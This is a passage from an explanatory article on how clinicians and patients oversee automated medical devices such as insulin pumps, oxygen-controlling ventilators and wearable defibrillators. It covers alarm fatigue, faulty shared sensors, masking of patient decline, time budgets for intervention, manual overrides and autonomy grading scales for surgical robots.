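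Suppose a machine stops 40 times a day and one stop in 10,000 means that a patient has been hurt. An operator would then see a dangerous stop about once every 250 working days, or about once a year. Pressing "proceed" would be right the other 9,999 times. An operator who presses it every time is partly complacent, but if all the stops look alike, even a careful operator has no basis for choosing which one to investigate.

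Manufacturers and hospitals can reduce the number of alarms, but this can also delay warnings. *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care* (Nair, Loganathan and colleagues, 2022) reports that ventilators which adjust oxygen automatically set off fewer alarms than manual control does, and that looser limits reduce the number further. With looser limits, however, a baby has to be sicker before an alarm sounds. Staff also don't always set the limits correctly. *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, a 2025 review, cites a study in which the upper saturation limit was wrong more than 70% of the time. An upper limit set too high leaves nurses unaware that a premature baby is getting too much oxygen, which can damage the eyes and lungs.

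Better sensors can make the problem worse. *From perception to response*, a 2026 review of 32 studies of wearable monitors on hospital wards, found that the monitors detect abnormalities that routine checks miss, but listed the burden of alerts among the main obstacles to using them.

### Not knowing which mode the device is in

A closed-loop device may switch between several control algorithms. The FDA gives the example of closed-loop anaesthesia, which might use one algorithm to put the patient to sleep, another to maintain the anaesthetic and a third to wake the patient. An anaesthetist who doesn't know which algorithm is running can misread a normal change in the dose, a problem engineers call mode confusion.

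Being unable to see what the device is doing is more dangerous when the device has stopped controlling anything. If the sensor on an automatic drug pump comes loose, for example, the pump may switch to a fallback mode that infuses at a fixed rate. The motor still turns and the drug still flows, so the pump looks the same from across the room, but it will no longer respond if the patient gets worse. To take over safely, the nurse needs to know that the mode has changed and why, how much drug the patient has already had, and the trend in vital signs. The FDA recommends that the screen show all of this.

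The information may also be spread over two screens. Nair and colleagues note that some ventilators with automatic oxygen control display saturation but have no saturation alarm, so the unit needs a second monitor to provide one. The two saturation readings sometimes disagree. In Nair's unit, nurses reposition or replace the probe, which usually resolves the difference. Until the readings agree, a nurse can't be sure which one reflects the baby's condition or whether the ventilator is acting on the wrong one.

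### When the device and the user share a faulty sensor

If the same sensor supplies both the controller and the display, the user is checking the device against the same reading the device is using. When that reading is wrong, adding a second screen doesn't help if it depends on the same measurement.

Good control makes this worse. For a steady error, the relationship is simple:

sensor reading = true glucose + sensor error

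An insulin pump adjusts insulin until the sensor's reading matches the target, so a sensor error leaves true glucose off target by the same amount. If the target is 110 milligrams per decilitre and the sensor reads 80 too low, the pump gives less insulin until the reading is 110 and true glucose is 190. The wearer sees perfect control on the screen. An alarm set for readings above 250 would not sound until true glucose passed 330. Real sensor errors vary and real pumps are more complicated, but a better controller will still hold the false reading closer to its target.

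On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a fault of this kind in its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors. People with diabetes wear these sensors on the body, and the sensors send readings to a phone, a handheld reader or an insulin pump. Some of them could give incorrect low readings. Abbott traced the problem to one production line, which had made about 3 million sensors for the US market, and estimated that about half of these had already expired or been used.

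By then, Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide and seven deaths "potentially associated" with the fault. By 7 January 2026, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with it. In February, the agency classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category.

These are counts of reports, so they don't establish that the sensor caused each injury, and they leave out people who never connected their injury to the sensor. Of the first 736 severe events reported, 57 occurred in the United States, and none of the deaths did. If at most 1.5 million of the affected US sensors had been used by then, there was at least one reported severe event for about every 26,000 sensors used. Because serious harm was rare per sensor, it was hard for any one wearer or doctor to suspect the product.

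False low readings can mislead a person directly. The FDA's notice describes people who eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin, because they believe their glucose is low. Both responses would make sense if it were low, but when the reading is false, they raise people's actual glucose.

An automated pump makes the same mistake without the person's involvement. A New Zealand notice, Pinnacle Health's *Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue*, says that false lows could lead Ypso pumps using the CamAPS control system to deliver less insulin, so that glucose and ketones rose to very high levels while the sensor still showed low readings. Ketones are acids that build up when the body lacks insulin. Some people were reportedly admitted to intensive care with diabetic ketoacidosis, the life-threatening condition that results.

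The FDA's figures don't show how many of the 860 injured people used an automated pump, so they don't establish whether false readings were more dangerous when a person or a pump received them. A person can also consider thirst, nausea or the memory of a large meal, while a pump usually has only the sensor and its own record of doses. The iLet, which Beta Bionics (2024) calls an autonomous insulin delivery system, can also take its readings from the Libre 3 Plus.

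Abbott and the FDA advise wearers to use a blood glucose meter when the readings don't match their symptoms or expectations. A meter is a good check because it measures a drop of blood independently of the sensor. But wearers must first suspect the sensor, which is meant to replace routine blood tests in treatment decisions. Someone who is asleep, or a four-year-old (the youngest intended user), may not notice a mismatch.

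Warnings also took time to reach people. On 28 November, New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe, told all users to check their sensors (*Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)*, 2025). Pinnacle Health's later notice said some affected sensors might still be in circulation, including some that suppliers had probably sent out after the recall.

Sensors that read too high are also dangerous. In September 2024, the FDA announced a recall of some Libre 3 sensors that could read too high (American College of Physicians [ACP], 2024). Two injuries were reported. If a sensor reads 60 too high, a pump with a target of 110 would aim for a true glucose of 50, low enough to cause confusion or worse, while the screen again shows 110.

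### How a ventilator can hide failing lungs

Even when every reading is correct, a device can hide a patient's decline from the user by compensating for it. The blood pressure controller did this when it made up for a slow bleed. A ventilator that controls oxygen can do the same, and its numbers are easier to follow.

For example, an adult with pneumonia might be on a ventilator that adjusts the oxygen it delivers to keep blood oxygen saturation at 94%. At 08:00 the patient needs 30% oxygen to stay at that level (ordinary air contains 21%). Fluid then gradually fills more of the lungs, so more blood passes through them without picking up oxygen. Each time saturation slips to 93%, the ventilator raises the oxygen a little and saturation returns to 94%. The figures below are illustrative.

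| Time | Oxygen delivered | Saturation on the screen | Saturation if oxygen had stayed at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 30% | 94% | 94% |
| 10:00 | 40% | 94% | 92% |
| 12:00 | 60% | 94% | 90% |
| 14:00 | 85% | 94% | 88% |
| 16:00 | 100% | 94% | 86% |
| 17:00 | 100% | 89% | 81% |

At 16:00 the patient is on pure oxygen, so the ventilator cannot increase it further. The lungs keep failing, and saturation starts to fall. An alarm set at 90% sounds shortly before 17:00. If the oxygen had stayed at 30%, the alarm would have sounded at noon. The nurse has lost almost five hours of warning, and the easiest treatment, more oxygen, is no longer available.

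A nurse controlling the oxygen by hand would have turned it up repeatedly rather than leave the patient on 30% all day, and by early afternoon would surely have called a doctor. The FDA warns manufacturers that with an automated device, the alarm may not sound and the user loses the warning that comes from having to keep changing the dose.

The decline was visible the whole time in the oxygen setting. Clinicians sometimes divide saturation by the fraction of oxygen the patient is breathing, as a rough measure of how well the lungs work. In this example, the ratio falls from 313 (94 ÷ 0.30) at 08:00 to 94 (94 ÷ 1.00) at 16:00, while saturation stays at 94%. The ventilator is designed to keep saturation steady, so a nurse who checks only saturation won't see the decline.

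Automatic oxygen control can improve treatment while leaving a nurse fewer dips in saturation to notice. *Closed-loop oxygen control improves oxygen therapy in acute hypoxemic respiratory failure patients* reports a crossover trial in adults on high-flow nasal oxygen, in which patients spent a median of 96.5% of the time in the best saturation range under automatic control and 89% under manual control.

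Doctors have discussed masking most often in premature babies. Nair and colleagues describe two ways it could happen. A baby with sepsis may need more and more oxygen, which the ventilator supplies while the infection goes untreated. A baby who stops breathing may need stimulation or pressure support, and extra oxygen can hide that need for a while. In their unit, staff watch the trend in baseline oxygen that one ventilator displays and alert a doctor if it rises by more than 5%. Under that rule, staff in the pneumonia example would have called a doctor before 10:00.

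There is little evidence about how often masking occurs. Nair and colleagues cite a survey of 192 British neonatal units, of which about 19 used automatic oxygen control. The survey produced one report of masking and two reports of a displaced probe that led the ventilator to give too much oxygen. People can only report the masking they discover, so a survey like this tends to undercount it.

A large trial suggests that masking does not cause much overall harm in well-staffed units. In *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes*, Franz, Maiwald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,082 extremely premature infants in 32 intensive care units to automatic or manual oxygen control. Death or one of three serious complications occurred in 39% of the automatic group and 41% of the manual group, and 9% of each group died. Four serious software incidents occurred,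 but they did not appear to harm the infants.

The trial stopped early because of poor recruitment, and its confidence interval ranges from 35% lower odds of a bad outcome with automatic control to 24% higher. It also compared outcomes, so it can't show whether staff recognised particular infections later. More importantly, it took place in intensive care units, where automatic control was added to routine manual care. Nair and colleagues think masking is generally not an issue when staff can observe the infants closely and continuously. The trial is consistent with that view, but it is much less reassuring about a ward where one nurse looks after many patients because the ventilators need so little attention.

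### What explanations can add

Users may also be unable to see why a device acted. The FDA notes that some control algorithm designs are easier to understand than others. Users can get some insight into how an algorithm built on a mathematical model of the body makes decisions, and they can compare one that follows a decision table with the clinical guideline it is based on. They may be able to do neither with a machine-learning model. For example, a doctor using polyp-detection software sees the mark on the screen but can't follow the calculation behind it.

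Simple algorithms can also be opaque at the bedside. Nair and colleagues describe a trial in which 15 premature babies spent 24 hours on each of two commercial oxygen controllers, OxyGenie and CLiO2. OxyGenie kept saturation in the target range for a median of 80.2% of the time, compared with 68.5% for CLiO2, but it also allowed more time below the range (14.7% against 9.3%). A nurse who moved from one machine to the other would need to expect different behaviour, and wouldn't learn that from the saturation display.

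An explanation from the device usually shows which inputs mattered most to a decision, but not whether those inputs were right. Suppose an insulin pump with a faulty sensor displays "insulin stopped because glucose is 65 and falling" when the true glucose is 250. The message is a complete and accurate account of what the pump did, but it also gives the wearer a persuasive reason to do nothing, or to eat sugar. It is still of some use to a wearer who is already suspicious, since it identifies the one reading to check with a blood glucose meter.

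Explanations of single decisions can fail to reveal a slow decline in the same way. The ventilator in the example could explain every step by reporting that saturation had slipped to 93% and that it had therefore raised the oxygen. Each explanation would be true, but a nurse could read them all without realising that the lungs were failing. A graph of the oxygen setting over eight hours would be far more useful, even though it would not explain the algorithm. It would also be impossible to read an explanation for every adjustment by a controller that makes hundreds an hour.

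Explanations help more when the user can examine the same evidence independently. If software highlights the part of a scan that led it to suspect a tumour, a radiologist can look at that area and disagree. But the highlighting gives little information about any tumour the software overlooked. Many explanation methods are also separate calculations that only approximate the model, so their explanations can be wrong.

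A better explanation might not have helped the operator at Tyler either. An AECL technician later testified that "dose input 2" meant the machine had delivered a dose that was either too high or too low. If the manual had said this, the operator would have known that Malfunction 54 concerned the dose. But the display showed 6 units out of 202, so the operator would most likely have concluded that the dose was too low.

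## Why might a user be unable to step in, even when the fault is visible?

A person who can see that a device is doing harm still needs enough time to respond and a control that works. The second overdose at Tyler was over before the operator could react. Other devices act more slowly, but the user may have no way to undo their effects. The user may also be a child, unconscious, or locked out of the controls.

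### A time budget for intervention

Intervention succeeds only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the correction to take effect < time to harm

The time a user has to step in is counted from when the fault begins. It must also cover the delay before the user's action takes effect, which is easy to forget. A nurse can stop a drug pump in a second, but the drug already in the patient keeps acting.

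RAPS calls a device autonomous if the user has no means of intervening in time, a narrower meaning than most writers use. By this test, a stop button that always works too late gives the user no control. RAPS adds that a computer can respond before a signal has passed from a person's eye to the brain and on to the hands.

The table below applies the budget to three faults: an implanted defibrillator about to deliver a needless shock, an insulin pump that has given too much insulin, and an anaesthetic infusion running too fast with an anaesthetist in the room. The times to notice, understand, decide and act are assumptions about an alert user.

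| Step | Implanted defibrillator | Insulin pump | Anaesthetic infusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 s | 20 min | 30 s |
| Understand | 10 s | 5 min | 1 min |
| Decide | 5 s | 2 min | 15 s |
| Act | 10 s | 3 min | 15 s |
| Correction takes effect | 0 s | 15 min | 2 min 15 s |
| **Total** | **30 s** | **45 min** | **4 min 15 s** |
| **Time to harm** | **10–19 s** | **65 min** | **10 min** |

The defibrillator's time to harm depends on how many fast heartbeats it must count before it acts. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026), a review of defibrillator studies, describes a standard setting that requires 18 fast beats out of 24 and a longer one that requires 30 out of 40. At 200 beats a minute, each beat lasts 0.3 seconds, so detection takes at least 5.4 seconds on the standard setting and 9 seconds on the longer one. Assuming the device then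 needs 5 to 10 seconds to charge, the shock comes 10 to 19 seconds after the fast rhythm begins.

A person with an implanted defibrillator has no button to suspend it. Clinicians can suspend most of these devices by holding a magnet over the chest, and the table is based on the optimistic assumption that someone has a magnet within reach. Even then, the magnet would come too late to prevent the first shock, though it could prevent a second.

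For the insulin pump, the time to harm comes from Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System* (2024), a guide for clinicians. The iLet's algorithm assumes that insulin peaks in the blood 65 minutes after a dose. Treating that peak as the moment of harm is a simplification, since glucose may become dangerously low before or after it. The correction in the table is sugar, because pausing the pump would come too late, and the table assumes that sugar takes 15 minutes to work.

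A wearer who is awake has 20 minutes to spare. If an alarm took 25 minutes longer to wake a sleeping wearer, the total would be 70 minutes, and the sugar would come too late to prevent the low but would still shorten it. The sensor's delay also takes up some of the available time. Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System User Guide* (2025) says that the sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, where changes appear later than in the blood.

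The anaesthetist has the widest margin. If the excess anaesthetic lowers the patient's blood pressure, the anaesthetist can slow the infusion and give norepinephrine. In Sriram and colleagues' study of anaesthetised pigs, automatically controlled norepinephrine took an average of 2.25 minutes to raise pressure by more than 15 millimetres of mercury, and the table uses that figure. The ten minutes to harm is an assumption, and a deeper fall in pressure would leave less time.

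Much of the margin depends on a quick diagnosis. If the anaesthetist first suspects bleeding and spends seven minutes looking for it, the total rises to 10 minutes 15 seconds. A clinician who is present notices a problem sooner, but may not understand it in time.

### Actions that nobody can take back

When a device's action is irreversible, how much it can do before anyone reacts matters more than how quickly it stops. A surgical cut, a shock and a dose of radiation cannot be undone. Insulin is a milder case because sugar can counteract it.

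Manufacturers can limit the damage by capping each action. In its clearance summary for the iLet, the FDA (2023) lists a maximum automatic dose of 3 units in response to a sensor reading, compared with 6 units for Control-IQ, an earlier system. Assuming one unit lowers an adult's glucose by 40 milligrams per decilitre, though sensitivity varies widely, a mistaken 3-unit dose could lower it from 170 to 50. The iLet can repeat the dose five minutes later, so the cap protects the wearer only if the algorithm also accounts for insulin it has already given.

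Meal doses may be more dangerous, because the iLet allows up to 24 units for one meal. Someone who announces dinner and then doesn't eat it has already received the insulin for it. Beta Bionics also warns that an accidental tap on the touchscreen can deliver insulin.

Another approach is to let the device counteract its own insulin. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) mentions a version of the iLet that can also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The trial tested the insulin-only version, which can respond to falling glucose only by giving less insulin or none.

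### Permission, skill and consciousness

Even with time to spare, the person who notices the fault may not have permission to correct it. The iLet has an optional passcode that guards against accidental presses and unauthorised use, and Beta Bionics suggests it for children and others who need a caregiver. The passcode could also lock out a teacher or babysitter who sees that something is wrong.

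A user who is allowed to take over may lack the skill to do so. According to ADCES, an American association of diabetes educators, the iLet has no manual mode because it contains no programmed doses to go back to. If the device fails, the wearer has to inject insulin or use another pump. Someone who has relied on the iLet for years may no longer know how much to take.

The harm itself can also leave the user unable to step in. Russell and colleagues counted low glucose as severe only if it impaired the person's thinking and required someone else's help. By that definition, people can't rescue themselves from a severe low, however well they understand the pump, so those who live alone have to act earlier, while they can still think clearly.

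Finally, stopping the device may be more dangerous than letting it run. Beta Bionics lists ketoacidosis, coma and death among the possible consequences of interrupted insulin delivery. Stopping norepinephrine can leave blood pressure too low in a patient with septic shock, and stopping an anaesthetic during an operation may wake the patient. A user who stops the device then has to provide the treatment another way, which takes longer than pressing a button and may require a second pump or another drug.

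### The iLet and the doses its wearer cannot change

The iLet is designed so that its wearer cannot make most dosing decisions. The FDA cleared its software in May 2023 for people aged six or older with type 1 diabetes. To start it, the user enters a body weight but no information about past treatment. Three algorithms then determine the doses. One sets background insulin every five minutes, another adds corrections when glucose is high, and a third gives insulin for meals. All three adapt to the wearer over time.

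With Control-IQ, users have to enter background rates, correction factors and the amount of insulin they need for a given amount of carbohydrate. With the iLet they can't enter any of these, give themselves an extra dose or change a dose that the algorithm has chosen. They have two ways of influencing the insulin they get:

- They can choose a glucose target of 110, 120 or 130 milligrams per decilitre, with a different one for sleep if they wish.
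- They can announce a meal as breakfast, lunch or dinner and describe its carbohydrate content as "usual for me", "more" or "less". According to Beta Bionics, "more" gives 150% of the usual dose and "less" gives 50%.

One reason for this design is that people make mistakes when they estimate carbohydrates and calculate doses. Russell and colleagues note that these errors can worsen glucose control, and that only about 20% of Americans with type 1 diabetes meet the usual long-term goal. A device that requires less arithmetic might help people who struggle with it.

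The design also prevents stacking, or taking another dose before an earlier one has finished working. A wearer who sees a reading of 250 an hour after a dose may well want more insulin, even though the first dose is only just reaching its peak. The iLet estimates how much insulin is still active before giving a correction. Training slides from Texas Children's, a hospital in Houston, list eliminating patients' stacking errors as a benefit. The Hospitalist quotes Anne Peters, a diabetes specialist at the University of Southern California, as saying that the system doesn't let its user "fidget with it".

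The manufacturer now lets iLet wearers pause insulin temporarily, though they still can't add any. The Texas slides describe an iLet without a suspend feature and list disconnecting the pump as one option for exercise. By July 2026, a comparison of insulin systems from ADCES (2026) listed a function for pausing insulin for a set time.

### What the iLet trial found

Russell and colleagues ran the pivotal trial, the main study supporting the iLet's clearance, at 16 American centres. They randomly assigned 326 people aged 6 to 79 to 13 weeks on the iLet or their usual insulin treatment. Everyone had a continuous glucose monitor.

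| Outcome | iLet (219 people) | Usual care (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Glycated haemoglobin, start to end | 7.9% to 7.3% | 7.7% to 7.7% |
| Median time below 54 mg/dl | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Severe lows | 10 in 10 people | 3 in 2 people |
| Severe lows per 100 participant-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |

Glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months, was 0.5 percentage points lower in the iLet group after adjustment (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.6). The iLet group also spent about 2.6 more hours a day in the target range.

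The difference in the rate of severe lows was not statistically significant (P = 0.39), but there were only 13 episodes, so the trial could easily have missed a real increase. If the difference were real, it would mean about one extra severe low a year for every 15 users. The two groups spent almost the same amount of time with glucose below 54 mg/dL, which is some evidence against a large increase.

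An extension study, in which 90 people from the usual-care group switched to the iLet for another 13 weeks, offers a little reassurance. *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch congress review, reports two severe lows before the switch and two after it, all four in the same adult.

Insulin also stopped by accident during the trial. The iLet group had 214 reported episodes of high glucose, and the medical monitor attributed nearly all to failures of the infusion set, the tube and needle that carry insulin into the body. The usual-care group had two reported episodes, but the comparison is unfair because the protocol required reports of infusion-set failures only from iLet users. Russell and colleagues recorded no ketoacidosis. The FDA reports two cases from infusion-set failures, but its summary covers all 440 participants, including a third group who used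 the iLet with a faster insulin.

The trial shows that most people can manage for three months without choosing their own doses and have better average glucose than under usual care. It doesn't show that withholding the override caused the improvement, because it compared whole systems, and about 30% of the usual-care group already had pumps that automated part of their dosing. To isolate the effect of the override, researchers would have to give everyone the same algorithm and let only half of them change its doses.

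Two children using the iLet had long periods of high glucose even though it was already giving as much insulin as its algorithm allowed. They were prescribed a separate long-acting insulin, which in effect overrode the device from outside. Such workarounds carry their own danger, because the iLet has no record of insulin from a syringe or pen and can't count it as insulin still active in the body.

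### A shock the wearer can hold off

The wearable defibrillator gives its user far more control. It is a vest with electrodes for people who may be at high risk of a dangerous heart rhythm for only a few weeks or months, for example after a heart attack. According to *Sudden cardiac death while waiting*, the vest warns the wearer with vibration, lights and sound when it detects a dangerous rhythm. A conscious wearer can delay the shock by pressing a response button. If the wearer has passed out and doesn't press it, the vest delivers a shock, and can deliver up to five in one episode.

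In the hospitals covered by *No beneficial use of the wearable cardioverter defibrillator among patients*, doctors set the response time for the fastest rhythms to 25 seconds. That is enough for a trained wearer who takes, say, three seconds to notice the alarm, five to understand it and two to press the button. The button also tests for consciousness, since a person who can press it still has enough blood reaching the brain. The test fails if a frightened relative presses the button for someone who has collapsed.

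Real-world data suggest that wearers use the button a good deal. *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* (Veltmann, Winter and colleagues, 2020) reports on 781 German patients who wore the vest for an average of 75 days. Twenty-two of them used the button to hold off shocks in 47 episodes. In 23 of these episodes, the fast rhythm came from the upper chambers of the heart, so a shock would have been unnecessary. Only two patients received an unnecessary shock. Without the button there might have been up to 25, although some episodes could have ended before the vest fired.

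The other 24 episodes were sustained ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm from the heart's lower chambers. Wearers who pressed the button were delaying treatment for a real danger. Veltmann and colleagues infer that the patients tolerated these rhythms, which stopped by themselves within minutes. Nobody died of a rhythm disturbance while using the vest, and a single shock ended each of the 13 episodes the vest treated. De Sensi and colleagues caution that a registry can't show what would have happened to the same patients under a different policy.

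Other studies give similar rates of unnecessary shocks. The table includes *Therapy duration and improvement of ventricular function in de novo heart failure* and two studies that De Sensi and colleagues summarise, the randomised trial VEST and the German nationwide study SCD-PROTECT.

| Study | Patients | Shocked for a dangerous rhythm | Shocked unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veltmann and colleagues | 781 | 10 (1.3%) | 2 (0.3%) |
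| *Therapy duration and improvement of ventricular function in de novo heart failure* | 1,300 | 7 (0.5%) | 9 (0.7%) |
| VEST | 1,524 | 20 (1.3%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| SCD-PROTECT | 19,598 | about 255 (1.3%) | 105 (0.5%) |

In the heart failure study, more patients received an unnecessary shock than a necessary one, partly because 17 of the 24 patients with dangerous rhythms held off the shock. Four of the nine unnecessary shocks came from electrical noise that the vest misread as a heartbeat.

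The button also creates work for the wearer. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* counted 3,019 false alarms among 134 patients at one hospital. Of those patients, 78 had false alarms, with an average of about 39 each. Wearers who are asleep must wake for each false alarm to avoid the risk of a needless shock, and they may lose patience with the vest.

### Does an override always make a device safer?

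An override can do harm as well as good, because users may overrule a device that is right, like the suspicious doctor who rejected correct answers from diagnostic software. With a device that acts, the size of each harm matters as well as the number of errors. The net effect is:

(wrong actions × share overridden × harm avoided) − (right actions × share overridden × harm caused)

Suppose a pump makes 1,000 dosing decisions and 10 of them are wrong. Its user corrects 8 of the 10 but also wrongly changes 2% of the 990 correct doses, or about 20. Overriding the pump then does more harm than good unless each error the user corrects would have been at least two and a half times as harmful as each error the user introduces. This condition is harder to meet with a more reliable pump, because the user has fewer errors to correct and can still wrongly change just as many correct doses.

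Wrongly overriding a wearable defibrillator could be fatal, but wearers probably cancel very few of the shocks they need, because the people who most urgently need one are usually unconscious and can't press the button. An insulin pump has no such safeguard, since people can feel well and confident while they take a second dose too soon.

An override that wrongly adds insulin is riskier than one that wrongly pauses it. An unneeded dose can cause a dangerous low in about an hour and can't be withdrawn, while a mistaken pause usually takes hours to cause serious harm and the wearer can end it at any time. This is a good argument for letting wearers pause insulin but not add it, as the iLet now does. The iLet also limits how long a pause can last, which protects wearers who forget to restart insulin.

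There is still a good case for having some way to stop a device, because designers can't foresee every fault. An algorithm working from a false sensor reading may not detect the error, even when the wearer feels ill and suspects the sensor. Data from ordinary use will tend to understate the value of such an override, because the faults that justify it are rare.

A device can sometimes avoid needless treatment by waiting, without human judgement. De Sensi and colleagues describe ADVANCE III, a randomised trial in 1,902 people with implanted defibrillators. Requiring 30 fast beats out of 40 before treatment, instead of 18 out of 24, reduced treatments by 37%, with no increase in fainting or deaths. At 200 beats a minute, the 12 extra beats take less than four seconds. Some dangerous rhythms stopped by themselves in that time, which is too short for a patient to decide whether to step in.

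Patients can also override any wearable device by taking it off. In the VEST trial, 48 people assigned to the vest died, and 36 of them were not wearing it at the time of death or of the event that led to it. People who were still using the vest wore it for about 23 hours a day, so most of the unprotected time came from those who had stopped using it. Some of the 36 would have died anyway, because the vest can't treat a failing heart and because sicker patients may have removed it in hospital.

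## How is a device's degree of autonomy assessed?

The wearer of an iLet insulin pump can pause insulin but not add it, while the wearer of a defibrillator vest can hold off a shock. To compare such devices, manufacturers and regulators must describe how much of the work each one does. One method divides a task into functions and records whether the person or the device performs each. The other gives the whole device a single level, usually from 0 to 5. A level is easier to quote, but two careful graders can agree on everything a device does and still give it different levels.

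### Four functions

The IEC published the function-by-function method in May 2017, in a technical report numbered IEC TR 60601-4-1. It is guidance for manufacturers, not a set of requirements. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, quote its formal definition of degree of autonomy, which is rather circular: a classification based on the properties of a device that relate to autonomy. The useful part is the list of four functions:

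- **Monitor:** gather information about the patient, the device and the effects of treatment.
- **Generate:** work out possible actions.
- **Select:** choose one of them.
- **Execute:** carry it out.

A nurse who adjusts norepinephrine by hand performs all four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it. If software proposes each new rate and the nurse approves it, the software generates and the nurse selects. A closed-loop controller generates, selects and executes, and it shares the monitoring with the nurse.

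Monitoring the patient is different from supervising the device. An insulin pump that reads a glucose sensor monitors its wearer, but it may be unable to detect when the sensor is wrong. A table that assigns the "monitor" role to the device therefore does not show whether anyone is checking the device.

The IEC offers descriptive, binary and weighted ways of recording the answers. If each of the four functions is assigned to either the person or the device, there are 16 possible patterns (2⁴). If the two can also share a function, there are 81 (3⁴). A scale from 0 to 5 reduces all of these patterns to six grades.

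The IEC also works through six examples, including a powered leg exoskeleton, a robot that reshapes bone and an automated external defibrillator. It treats instrument exchange on a surgical robot and a surgeon's remote control of such a robot as two different examples. One machine can therefore have a separate description for each task.

### Levels from 0 to 5

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed the best-known autonomy scale for medical robots in 2017, borrowing the idea of levels from self-driving cars. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) adapted it for surgery as the Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR).

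| Level | Yang and colleagues | LASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy: the robot only follows the user's commands | The surgeon operates without a robot |
| 1 | Robot assistance: the robot guides or supports a user who keeps continuous control | The surgeon controls every movement, and the robot steadies, limits or tracks it |
| 2 | Task autonomy: the robot performs a task that a person starts | The robot carries out a preprogrammed task, using information the surgeon provides |
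| 3 | Conditional autonomy: the robot proposes strategies, and a person chooses or approves one | The robot proposes plans for the particular patient, the surgeon selects or revises one, and the robot carries it out |
| 4 | High autonomy: the robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | The robot selects the best plan, the surgeon approves it and supervises, and the robot can finish without help |
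| 5 | Full autonomy: the robot performs an entire operation | The robot plans and completes the whole procedure without approval or help |

The two scales look similar but define level 0 differently. Yang and colleagues put a robot that only copies the surgeon's hand movements at level 0. LASR uses level 0 only for surgery without a robot, so the same robot is at level 1 on that scale.

### The new ISO scale

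Since June 2026, manufacturers of devices that use machine learning have had another scale, in the International Organization for Standardization's *Medical devices* (2026), technical specification ISO/TS 24971-2. The specification explains how to apply the general risk management standard to these devices, but excludes those that use large language models or other generative AI. According to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), Annex D of the specification presents six levels, from 0 (manual support) to 5 (full autonomy with continuous learning), alongside the IEC's functions.

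The top level, level 5, seems to combine acting without human supervision with continued learning, but a device can have one without the other. Software can keep learning while a doctor confirms every result, and an implanted defibrillator can run for years on a fixed algorithm with nobody involved in its decisions. If level 5 requires both, a device that acts entirely alone but has stopped learning would be graded lower, even though its patient gets no more supervision than the patient of a level 5 device.

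The earlier guide for the same kind of device, BSI and AAMI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), instead reproduced a set of risk categories for medical software in its Annex D and suggested a "possible adaptation" of them to autonomous systems. The IMDRF (2014), a forum of medical device regulators, had defined these categories by how much the software's information matters to a healthcare decision and how serious the patient's condition is. Software that diagnoses strokes is in the highest category, and software that only informs the care of a mild condition is in the lowest.

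The 2026 annex starts from how people and devices divide the work, whereas the 2023 annex started from the consequences of an error. The old categories had also become less secure by then, as the law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted that the forum's newer draft guidance seemed to move away from assigning specific risk categories. The new starting point makes the annex more useful for describing autonomy, but manufacturers now have to assess severity separately.

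CEN's *Medical devices* (2026), the final draft of the specification, describes autonomy as the ability to generate treatment options, select the best one and execute it. The draft does not include monitoring in that description and instead calls human oversight "critical" to safe use, which assumes that someone can provide it.

### What the FDA has cleared

Lee and colleagues used LASR to grade the surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. They searched two FDA clearance databases and a register of device identifiers, screened 37,981 records and reviewed 6,445 full reports. Of these reports, 1,620 covered just 49 robots, because many were for different versions of the same machine. They graded each robot by its highest capability. They left out radiotherapy and focused-ultrasound robots, which work without an incision.

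| LASR level | Robots | Robots with clinical test data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 (86%) | 13 | Da Vinci, which the surgeon controls from a console |
| 2 | 4 (8%) | 3 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
| 3 | 3 (6%) | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone for joint replacements |
| 4 or 5 | 0 | – | – |

Of the other two robots at level 3, one positions needles for prostate biopsies and the other harvests hair follicles for transplants. The FDA first cleared these two in 2011 and the bone-milling robot in 2015. The more recent growth has been at level 2, where the FDA first cleared three of the four robots in 2017 or later.

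Lee and colleagues note that since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to emphasise that surgeons directly and continuously control them. Seven of the 49 robots don't fit that description, though that number depends on some debatable grades. For example, the review puts TMINI, a handheld tool for knee surgery that compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand, at level 2, but a grader could argue for level 1 because the surgeon is still holding the tool.

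The review's last search was on 11 December 2023. In August 2024, Procept BioRobotics announced that the FDA had cleared HYDROS, the successor to its AquaBeam, which has AI software that helps plan the treatment. If the surgeon starts from a plan the software proposes, HYDROS may belong at level 3, even though its waterjet does much the same job as AquaBeam's. Moon Surgical's Maestro fits level 2 when it keeps a chosen instrument in the camera's view, because the surgeon selects a narrow task and the software performs it.

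### Autonomous surgery in the laboratory

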